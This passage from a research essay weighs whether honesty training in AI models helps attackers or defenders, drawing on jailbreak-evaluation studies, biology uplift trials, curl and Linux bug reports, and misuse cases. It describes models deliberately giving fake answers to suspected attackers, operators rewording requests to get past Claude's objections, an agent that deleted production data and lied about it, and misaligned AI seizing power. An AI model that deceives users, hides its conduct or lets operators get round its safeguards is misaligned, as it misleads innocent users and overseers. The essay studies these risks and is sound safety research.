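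In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) re-tested 154 of the fake answers with newer methods, all using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Five existing methods accepted 57% to 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. Adding web search to the simplest method made almost no difference (57.8% without search, 57.1% with it). Wu and colleagues' own method, which checks each step of an answer against online sources and then checks the order of the steps, still accepted 42%.

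The researchers assumed the 154 answers were wrong because the models had chosen to be dishonest, but they didn't independently confirm this. Some of the 42% may therefore have been correct, in which case the models would have helped an attacker they meant to mislead.

### The case for misleading attackers

An attacker who is refused knows it immediately and can try another source, but one who believes a fake answer may spend weeks on it and perhaps expose themselves when it fails. The maintainer with 100 bug reports was likewise worse off with random labels than with none. So if a model can tell who is malicious, a convincing lie could protect the public better than a refusal.

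Lies can also disrupt automated attacks. Panfilov and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to act as a honeypot, a trap that looks like a successful target. They then ran a program that searches for text that gets past a model's refusals, using an automatic judge to measure success. The search settled on text that the judge considered successful, but according to the probes, this text triggered fake answers 96% of the time.

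Deliberately wrong answers may even hinder attackers whom the model doesn't deceive. Attackers who know that some answers are fake have to check the real ones too, which delays them wherever checks are slow. Honesty training that removed the fake answers would save them that time.

### The case against

Much of this protection disappears when attackers check the model's answers. Someone who asks for a program can run it, and several of the groups Anthropic investigated in 2026 already tested their agents' results. Attackers who discover that a model lies to them can ignore it, which leaves them in about the same position as if it had refused.

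A fake answer can also give away more than a refusal. According to Panfilov and colleagues, models make these answers subtly incorrect, which means much of the content may be true, and an expert who spots the error might still find the rest useful. Unlike refusing, misleading someone safely requires the model to know the right answer and judge correctly that its altered version is harmless.

Deliberately wrong answers would also harm innocent users, because models can't reliably tell who is malicious. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask a model about computer security, and 100 of them are attackers. The model recognises 90 of the attackers and wrongly suspects 1% of everyone else. If it lies to everyone it suspects, it misleads 90 attackers and 999 innocent people, some of whom may be trying to protect a hospital's network. If it refused instead, those people would at least know to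 look elsewhere.

Deliberately wrong answers also mislead evaluators, in either direction. If a judge accepts them as real, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Wu and colleagues applied their method to samples from four public collections of jailbreaks, and in three of them it rejected between 22% and 51% of the supposed successes, though many of the rejected answers may have been honest mistakes. An evaluator who sees that the answers are wrong may instead conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge that it is in fact hiding. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue more generally in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations must allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. Training a model to deceive people it distrusts makes that problem worse, because the model may come to distrust its evaluators.

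Panfilov and colleagues warn that lying to malicious users could also spread to other areas. The rise in toxicity after 100 misleading trivia answers suggests that this worry is reasonable.

These drawbacks are large, and the protection varies so unpredictably between models from the same company that no developer could rely on it. Honesty training that replaced fake answers with open refusals would probably make the public only slightly less safe from hacking, because attackers can often check quickly whether an answer works. The loss of safety might be greater in fields where checking is slow.

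Developers who still want decoys don't have to train the model itself to lie. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a separate defender that sends attackers fake answers designed to look like successful jailbreaks. In one experiment, an average of 91% of these answers fooled automatic judges built on three OpenAI models. But the researchers had told the defender what each malicious request was about, so the experiment couldn't measure how many innocent users it would have deceived.

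## What biological uplift studies show

If false reports from AI models seriously hold malicious users back anywhere, they probably do so in biology, where it can take weeks to find out whether a laboratory step worked. An attacker on a network often learns within minutes whether a stolen password works. Researchers have run several trials of how much AI models help people with biological work, and most of them recorded something about the models' errors or the users' misplaced confidence. But no trial has isolated honesty as a variable, so its effect can only be inferred from studies designed to measure other things.

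### Slow checks and ambiguous failures

Slow tests limit how many ideas a person can try. Suppose a model suggests ten ways to solve a problem and sounds equally sure of them all, but only two work. Someone who can test each suggestion in a minute can try all ten. Someone who needs two weeks per test, can run only one at a time and has eight weeks can try only four, with a one in three chance of missing both that work. Honest statements of confidence would barely help the first person, but they could decide whether the second succeeds.

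Laboratory failures are also hard to interpret. If a password doesn't work, the report that it worked was false. If an experiment fails, the model's advice may have been wrong, or the person may have carried out good advice badly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model's advice is right 80% of the time, that wrong advice never works, and that a person succeeds with right advice at a rate $s$. After a failed experiment,

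$$\Pr(\text{advice was wrong} \mid \text{experiment failed}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,(1-s)}$$

If a model's advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, and wrong advice always makes an experiment fail, then a failed experiment raises that chance to 71% for an expert who succeeds 90% of the time with right advice. The expert therefore has good reason to suspect the model. For a novice who succeeds only 20% of the time with right advice, the chance rises to just 24%, so the novice has learned almost nothing about the model from weeks of work.

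Based on the same numbers, better advice probably wouldn't help the novice much. If the advice were always right, the novice's chance of success per attempt would rise from 16% to 20%, and the expert's from 72% to 90%. Honesty training would achieve less than that, because when a model lacks the right answer, the training can only make it say so.

A person may therefore get little help from a model for three reasons. The model may lack the information they need, they may lack the hands-on skill to use it, or they may misjudge which of the model's answers are correct. Honesty training mainly addresses the third problem. It can also help when the model lacks the information, because a user who is told that an answer is uncertain can look elsewhere, but it does not improve hands-on skill.

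### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, models did extremely well on written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a novice could use a model's answers to do real laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest trial of its kind. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly given access to the leading models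 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked responses from them can't explain the result. The staff who judged the work didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about moderate effects. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

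Most other measures leaned towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated the benefit for a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

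False answers clearly hindered one task that involved assembling DNA. The models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. The AI group did worse than the internet group at only one of the 22 steps, the final stage of this task.

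The best explanation here seems to be that the models lacked the right answers. An honest warning about this would have sent participants back to the internet, which was all the other group had, and that group didn't do much better. The warning would probably have saved some wasted effort without helping many more people succeed.

There is also much evidence that novices lacked hands-on skill. So few passed the opening test, measuring small amounts of liquid precisely, that the researchers loosened the requirement on the second day. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one.

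It's harder to tell how much misplaced trust mattered. Hong and colleagues hypothesise that novices may not have known enough to recognise wrong or incomplete answers. However, all participants had four hours of training on how to use models, including how to deal with false output. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

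This fits the earlier finding that people learn to distrust a bad assistant once they get feedback, though they can't tell from that general distrust alone which answers to reject.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that were done at a computer and required no hands-on skill. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked in only one condition and usually did a single task.

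Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but their figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of accuracies is closer to the definition of uplift in the first section. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

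Both trials used models of about the same generation, but the benefit was large for work at the computer and small in the laboratory. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was a major obstacle for Active Site's novices. However, the trials also had different tasks and participants, and Active Site's result is imprecise enough that the gap may be smaller than it looks.

One exception suggests that the models helped mainly by supplying knowledge. In a long virology task, novices with models scored 53% and novices without them scored 58%, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper beforehand, so the models had less knowledge to add. The comparison is flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

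Surprisingly, novices who used models may have lost more by rejecting true answers than by believing false ones. Models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. On one set of molecular biology problems, novices with models scored 25%, experts 33% and models alone 49%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Of the novices with models, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers.

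A model that could reliably indicate when it was right would have helped these novices. The gap between 25% and 49% roughly shows how much they could have gained on those problems, but honesty wasn't the only way to gain it. Simply deferring to the model would have closed much of the gap, and some of it probably existed because novices chose weaker models or asked worse questions.

The novices were also overconfident about their final answers. When they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. The models made people more confident overall, but also somewhat better calibrated. This outcome was much better than in the film experiment described earlier, where the advice was nearly always wrong.

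Refusals don't explain the remaining errors, since about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues add that a plausible false answer often deters people better than a refusal, but their trial didn't compare the two, so it provides little support for the claim.

### Biologists with a model

Developers publish a system card with most new models, describing what the model can do and how they tested its safety. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports two trials with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. In one, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

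| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. The best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that only an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

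In the last two rows of the table, the biologists did not do clearly better than the model did alone, as they should have if they had been good at spotting its mistakes. The groups are small, and the model had extra tools when it worked alone, so chance or the tools could be hiding some benefit from human review. But people with doctorates in biology seem to have left at least some of the model's errors uncorrected after two working days.

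In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. External graders judged that no plan both benefited a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten biologists had the model, so the trial can't show how much it helped them.

### What expert reviewers found

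Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to probe Mythos Preview and rate it from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts most often complained that it favored elaborate approaches over simpler, practical ones. They also found that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as well-established facts, so users couldn't rely on its confidence to tell good claims from bad. The boastful agent in the first section had the same problem.

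The problem remained in Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card Anthropic published in September 2026. Reviewers found that the model offered optimistic plans and assured users that real obstacles wouldn't matter. It readily revised its plans when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. This is probably the second-clearest statement by a developer, after the account of GTG-1002, that flaws in a model's reporting limit the harm it can do. Anthropic also says it is working to fix the calibration problem, which would remove one of its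 reasons for judging the model less dangerous.

Better calibration would leave the other three weaknesses in place. Labeling guesses as guesses wouldn't improve a model's figures, although it would show the user which ones to test first. The effect on the plans is less certain. The model might have revised them readily because it had unstated doubts, which honesty training could bring out. Or it might revise a plan whenever someone objects, in which case the revised plan isn't necessarily better.

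The reviewers generally used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusal training, and Anthropic thinks the calibration problems may be worse in this version. A malicious user of the released model might therefore find it somewhat better calibrated than the reviewers did.

A poorly calibrated model can still be dangerous. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "much less clear" than with earlier models whether the model fell below the threshold for novel weapons. The company thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its widely available model Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift.

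These models made overconfident claims but were still useful enough to worry their developer, much as Claude's false results didn't stop GTG-1002. Anthropic released their successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Five cases involving working scientists

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biology cases alongside the hacking cases. All involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It was concerned because they had got around its regional restrictions, often hid what they were doing, and worked on subjects with both medical and military uses. The cases are therefore better evidence of what skilled biologists want from a model than of what attackers want.

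In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these models' help with data analysis and study design was mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

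Another case involved an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer set it up to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude for computational work on toxins, largely with medical aims. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. Honesty training might not prevent this, because a vague statement can still be true.

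Anthropic doesn't mention false claims by Claude in any of these cases. They probably wouldn't have mattered much in the clerical work, since a specialist can see that a summary is wrong by reading it. A specialist can also check a grant application for obvious mistakes fairly quickly. But only experiments can show whether its central hypothesis is correct, so a false claim about how promising it is could waste months. Honesty should therefore matter more, even to specialists, as models take over more of the scientific judgment as well as the paperwork.

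### Whom honesty would help most

Honesty seems likely to help experts less than novices, because experts can judge a model's claims for themselves. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found some support for this. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't know how tended to carry the errors into their later work.

But expertise is narrow. Several of the experts who reviewed Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might partly be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. The biologists in the protocol trial had doctorates and still missed errors that would have ruined the procedure.

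Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card describes an exercise that gives a sense of how much specialist knowledge adds. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologist was a specialist in plant disease on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three.

The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The specialists' small advantage came from noticing technical details, such as a drawback of combining certain resistance genes, which the model hadn't flagged. Honesty training would have erased part of that advantage if the model had information about the drawback and left it out, but not otherwise.

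Novices need honest reports more than experts do but are often less able to use them. In the invented example at the start of this section, perfect advice raised the novice's chance of success by 4 percentage points and the expert's by 18. Trained scientists working outside their specialty may gain the most from honesty, because they have the skill to act on a true report but lack the knowledge to recognise a false one. For a specialist in exactly the right subject, the main benefit would be saving time.

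This ranking is a guess, because none of these trials compared experts working in a laboratory with and without a model. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the Active Site trial, calls for researchers to start piloting studies of how much AI helps experts. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

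The evidence from biology for premise 1 is fairly good. Reviewers found overconfident claims and guesses in Anthropic's models in April and September 2026, though they didn't measure how often these occurred. Premise 2 also looks stronger here than it did for break-ins and data theft, because laboratory checks are slow and a failed experiment may not reveal whether the model was at fault. But for novices, a lack of hands-on skill probably matters more than false reports, so the premise applies best to people with laboratory training.

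As with the hacking cases, comparing one model with a more capable successor can't show what honesty contributes. In a cleaner trial, two groups of scientists would get the same model and the same answers on a harmless problem, such as the crop disease, but only one group would see how confident the model was in each answer. Any difference between the groups would come from seeing the model's confidence. Repeating the trial with novices, generalists and specialists would show who gains most from that information.

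## Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Attackers and defenders use the same models, so honesty training should help defenders too. Premise 4 fails if that help, or some other effect of honesty, offsets everything attackers gain from more honest reports. Some philosophers worry more broadly that almost anything that makes AI systems do what people want will also help people who want to do harm.

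### The general argument about alignment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about AGI, by which they mean hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever directs it. They add that current systems may pose a milder form of the same tradeoff.

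The philosopher Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that the danger depends on whose goals the system shares. A system that shared the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally would not help one of them harm another. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to carry out a long criminal plan. Whether alignment research increases misuse is therefore an empirical question about particular techniques.

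They also answer critics who doubt that misaligned AI would seize power, since it might gain little from extreme power or might act out of habit instead of pursuing a single goal. In response, they argue that power would be easy for a vastly superior system to acquire and useful for many goals, and that training could also instill power-seeking habits. If the critics were right, alignment would prevent less harm, and its effect on misuse would matter more in the tradeoff.

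The techniques differ in how much they help malicious people. Most developers train models on feedback, from people or from another model, to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to spread hazardous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A model without training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be much less dangerous.

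Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, like the steering that weakened refusals in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. It gives fine control over behaviour, for good or bad aims, but only to people with access to the model's internals. Those people are the model's developers and anyone who steals it, or anyone at all if the developers have published it.

Robustness research favours defenders most. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs without giving the model new goals, so it could block some misuse and has no obvious way of causing more.

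A very capable system might also resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but doubt it would be enough. Developers may make systems only partly resistant, and customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Some safety researchers also want AI systems to accept correction from outside, which would make it easier for the wrong people to redirect them.

### Whether honesty falls under it

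Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name honesty together with helpfulness, and the harm they describe comes from a model sharing dangerous facts. A truthful report that a break-in failed contains no such facts. But they also argue, more basically, that without any alignment, AI would be too unpredictable for anyone to carry out a catastrophic plan with it. This argument does apply to a model's reports on its own results, because agents that make false claims are less predictable. Honesty training would therefore remove some of that obstacle.

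More honest reporting would probably remove only a small part of the obstacle that unreliable models pose to attackers. The paper compares aligned models with a system that has had no alignment training, but the models on sale already follow instructions well. Most of the misuse risk it describes therefore comes from training that developers did long ago. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations even though the model it used sometimes fabricated data. The paper also calls its conclusion speculative and accepts that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they all increase misuse.

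### What a mistake costs each side

Many security writers think that AI's errors hurt defenders more than attackers. In *The AI Efficacy Asymmetry Problem*, Donoso (2026), an executive at Beazley Security, concludes that an 80% success rate is great for an attacker but risky for a defender. An attacker whose agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist can try another one, and loses only the cost of running the model. A defender's agent that misreads an alert might cut off a server that the whole company depends on.

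The personal essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* adds that people forgive human mistakes more readily than automated ones. An analyst who isolates the wrong machine has to explain what happened, but defenders usually stop using an agent that makes the same mistake. They may therefore get no benefit from an agent that is right most of the time.

If this view is correct, honesty training should favour defenders, because false reports harm defenders more than attackers. As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 80 of which are right, and each right action gains 1 point. An honest version of the agent is no more skilled, but it labels 75 of its proposals as high-confidence, and 72 of those are right. The table shows the best total the user can expect.

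| Cost of a wrong action | Without stated confidence | With stated confidence | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 78 (act on all) | 78 (act on all) | 0 |
| 1 point | 60 (act on all) | 69 (act on the 75) | 9 |
| 9 points | 0 (act on none) | 45 (act on the 75) | 45 |
| 30 points | 0 (act on none) | 0 (act on none) | 0 |

Donoso's attacker belongs in the first row and the defender in the third. Honesty changes nothing for the attacker, but it lets the defender use an agent that would otherwise be unusable, with people handling the other 25 cases.

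But an attacker belongs in the third row rather than the first when a failed attempt alerts the victim or ruins a valuable exploit, as with the noisy browser exploit that Proofpoint described. Reliability matters even more when an intrusion has many steps. If ten steps in a row must succeed unnoticed and each has an 80% chance, the whole attempt works about 11% of the time. At 96% per step, the rate for the honest agent's confident proposals, it works about 66% of the time. However, the agent may not produce enough confident proposals for the attacker to choose from.

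So how much someone loses when they fail matters more than whether they are attacking or defending. AI may be reducing that loss for some attackers. According to Anthropic, the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. A group that can replace its tools so easily loses less when one fails, although it may still lose its access to the victim.

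*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* points out that defenders control the sensors and records on their own networks, so they can check a model's suggestion against what really happened, test a response before using it, and reverse it if it goes wrong. This advantage also makes honesty less valuable to defenders, because those who have built these safeguards depend less on what the model reports. Many haven't built them, and small organisations may never be able to afford them.

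Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to favour attackers in the short term but thought it could eventually favour defenders. They found that defenders had hardly begun to use AI to assess and fix flaws. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, imagine organisations eventually finding and repairing flaws in their own software automatically. An agent's honesty about its results would matter a great deal there, because if it falsely reported a successful repair, everyone would believe the software was safe while the flaw remained.

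### AI-written bug reports

The best evidence of how true and false reports of security flaws affect defenders comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Outsiders send these reports to the software's maintainers, and for some projects AI now helps write nearly all the reports.

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. During 2025, worthless AI-written reports flooded the project. Every report took up three or four members of its seven-person security team for anywhere from half an hour to three hours each, as Stenberg described it while the project still paid rewards for valid reports. In one week that December, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 20 December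 2025 counted no confirmed ones.

AI tools were finding real flaws at the same time. They had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce in mid-December, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025.

Stenberg tried to keep the bad reports out. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

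The reports then improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne after a short absence. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, described a similar change in a comment quoted by Willison (2026).

| Project and period | Reports | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| curl, 2024 | Starting level | About 15% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
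| curl, 2025 | More than twice the starting level | Lower |
| curl, spring 2026 | 4 to 5 times the starting level | 15 to 16% confirmed |
| Linux kernel, about 2024 | 2 to 3 a week | Not stated |
| Linux kernel, 2025 | About 10 a week | The increase was all "AI slop" |
| Linux kernel, early 2026 | 5 to 10 a day | Most correct |

The two projects' figures aren't comparable, because curl's percentage leaves out reports of ordinary bugs, whose share has also risen. In what Stenberg calls a quick and unscientific poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, told him they saw the same trend.

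When a reader asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards must also have put off some careless reporters. Google has since paused its own rewards for open-source flaws because most automated submissions weren't valid, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. But curl's policy can't explain why reports to the Linux kernel improved too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, couldn't explain the improvement, and told The Register, in *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), that "the world switched" about a month before the interview.

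None of this shows that the models became more honest. They may just have become better at finding real flaws, or reporters may have started testing their claims before sending them. Whatever the cause, the change is useful evidence of what happens to defenders when false reports become less common.

### From too many false reports to too many true ones

Better reports didn't reduce the maintainers' workload. The share of curl's reports that were confirmed only returned to its 2024 level while the number of reports rose four- or fivefold, so the number of unconfirmed reports must have risen about as much. On one day in May the project received 18 reports, as many as in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026.

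A true report also creates more work than a false one. For each real vulnerability, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the flaw appeared, write a detailed public advisory, and keep the reporter and the rest of the team informed. An honest model could shorten the first two steps, but the remaining work increases when more reports are true. By late May, Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had raised concerns for the first time.

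curl's maintainers eventually refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and knew of no harm from it. He also worked with security teams that took no break, and their reports kept coming. In October, the maintainers prepared to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including curl's third high-severity vulnerability since 2021. Later that month, they began asking people to report less serious flaws in public, which Stenberg hoped would spread the work among more people.

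The kernel's maintainers struggled with duplicate reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools, often on the same day (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* adds that most reports were solid and that Torvalds asked people to send a patch with each one. Tarreau (2026) proposed new rules that would send more reports straight to the teams responsible for the code. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000.

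Duplicates are also bad news because an attacker with the same tools can probably find a flaw that several honest researchers found on the same day. Stenberg makes this point in *High-Quality Chaos* and adds that getting fixed versions to users takes even longer than writing the fixes. Maintainers have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. More accurate reports save both sides checking time, but checking is a smaller part of the job for defenders than for attackers.

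Defenders still gained a lot. AI tools that the curl team used before May led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Attackers can no longer use a fixed flaw once people update. Almost none of the flaws in curl were severe.

### Real bugs with inflated labels

The false claims that remain in these reports are often about how serious a problem is. In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos ran it on curl's code, and the report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg's team agreed with one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The same report listed about twenty other bugs with hardly any false alarms, so the model was evidently better at finding bugs than at judging which ones were security vulnerabilities.

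Stenberg later sorted a larger batch of 45 findings, which had a similar pattern. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last one would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, reported 22 issues in its review, and curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026.

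Inflated labels may hurt attackers more than defenders. Of the 45 findings, 41 were useful to curl, because a maintainer wants to fix ordinary bugs too, but at most five would have been useful to an attacker. An attacker would therefore have to check at least nine findings for each useful one, and a maintainer about 1.1. A model that honestly separated vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs would save the attacker most of that effort, but would mainly help the maintainer decide which problems to fix first.

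This is evidence against the view that honesty helps defenders more than attackers, at least for finding flaws. It isn't conclusive, because attackers can often test whether a flaw is usable, and the five vulnerabilities weren't serious enough to be much use to an attacker. But it shows that the same false claim can harm an attacker more than a defender, even when neither acts on it.

### To whom the model is honest

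Maintainers also see only what the researcher who used the model chooses to put in a bug report. If the model warns that a flaw is probably harmless, the researcher can delete the warning and call the flaw critical. Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate a problem. Maintainers can therefore count on a model's honesty only when they run the model themselves.

In influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion, a model's honesty towards its user can do little for anyone else. In a case that Anthropic ties to a Russian state-media operation, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator then told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Claude's honesty helped the operator see which claims were weak, but it didn't protect the people who would read them.

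Other operators worked around Claude's objections in similar ways. One who ran a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic had Claude help score local staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the loyalty criterion, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept it. While working on a platform that targeted Malaysian voters, Claude found no support for allegations against named people and identified one document as political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

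These operators didn't gain much from the warnings, because a propagandist can use a claim whether or not it is true. Someone in Bangladesh who generated hundreds of fake stories with Claude wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", so they already knew the stories were false. An honest warning might help a careful propagandist avoid claims that journalists could easily disprove. Even so, honesty towards the user probably helps influence operations less than it helps hacking, where the attacker needs the facts to be right.

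A model that was also honest towards readers would hinder attackers. *Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes, so such a model couldn't present an unverified claim as confirmed just because its user asked. But models also write fiction, advertisements and speeches for people whose opinions they may not share, and developers would have to decide when such text counts as the model's own statement. Training a model to report its own work truthfully doesn't settle that question, and it wouldn't by itself have stopped the Russian operator.

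### What honesty about conduct adds

The balance is more favourable to defenders when an agent is honest about its conduct. Defenders run agents on their own systems, so they need to know if an agent has deleted something or gone beyond its instructions. Donoso mentions an agent that deleted a company's production data and then lied about it. An attacker's agent does most of its damage on other people's systems, and the attacker mainly cares about that damage if it raises an alarm.

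Developers and outside overseers gain even more, since AISI's hacking tests showed that they can't yet rely on models to admit to cheating. More honest reports from models about their own conduct would reduce the danger that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear from misaligned systems, while giving attackers relatively little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think research with both these effects is possible in principle, though they don't apply the idea to honesty.

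These benefits don't directly refute premise 4, which is only about how much attackers are helped. A model's honesty about its conduct would count against the premise only if it also exposed or hindered attacks, as it might if the model truthfully told a victim or an investigator what its operator had ordered. Claude's objections in the Malaysian case left a written record of what its operator had ordered, but Anthropic doesn't say that the record helped it find the operation.

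The case against premise 4 therefore depends mostly on defenders' gains from honesty about outcomes. Those gains look larger than attackers' in automated responses to alerts, where one wrong action can shut down a company. They look smaller in the search for exploitable flaws, where maintainers already have more true reports than they can comfortably handle. Nobody has measured both sides' gains using the same model before and after honesty training, so the premise has been neither proven nor disproven. The balance may change as more defenders run capable models on their own code, since they would then see any uncertainty in the model's output directly instead of only what an outside reporter chose to pass on.

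## How laboratories can handle the tradeoff

Developers have to decide how honest to make their models before anyone has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from that honesty. They have four broad options, which they can combine.

| Policy | Cost to honest users | What malicious users lose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
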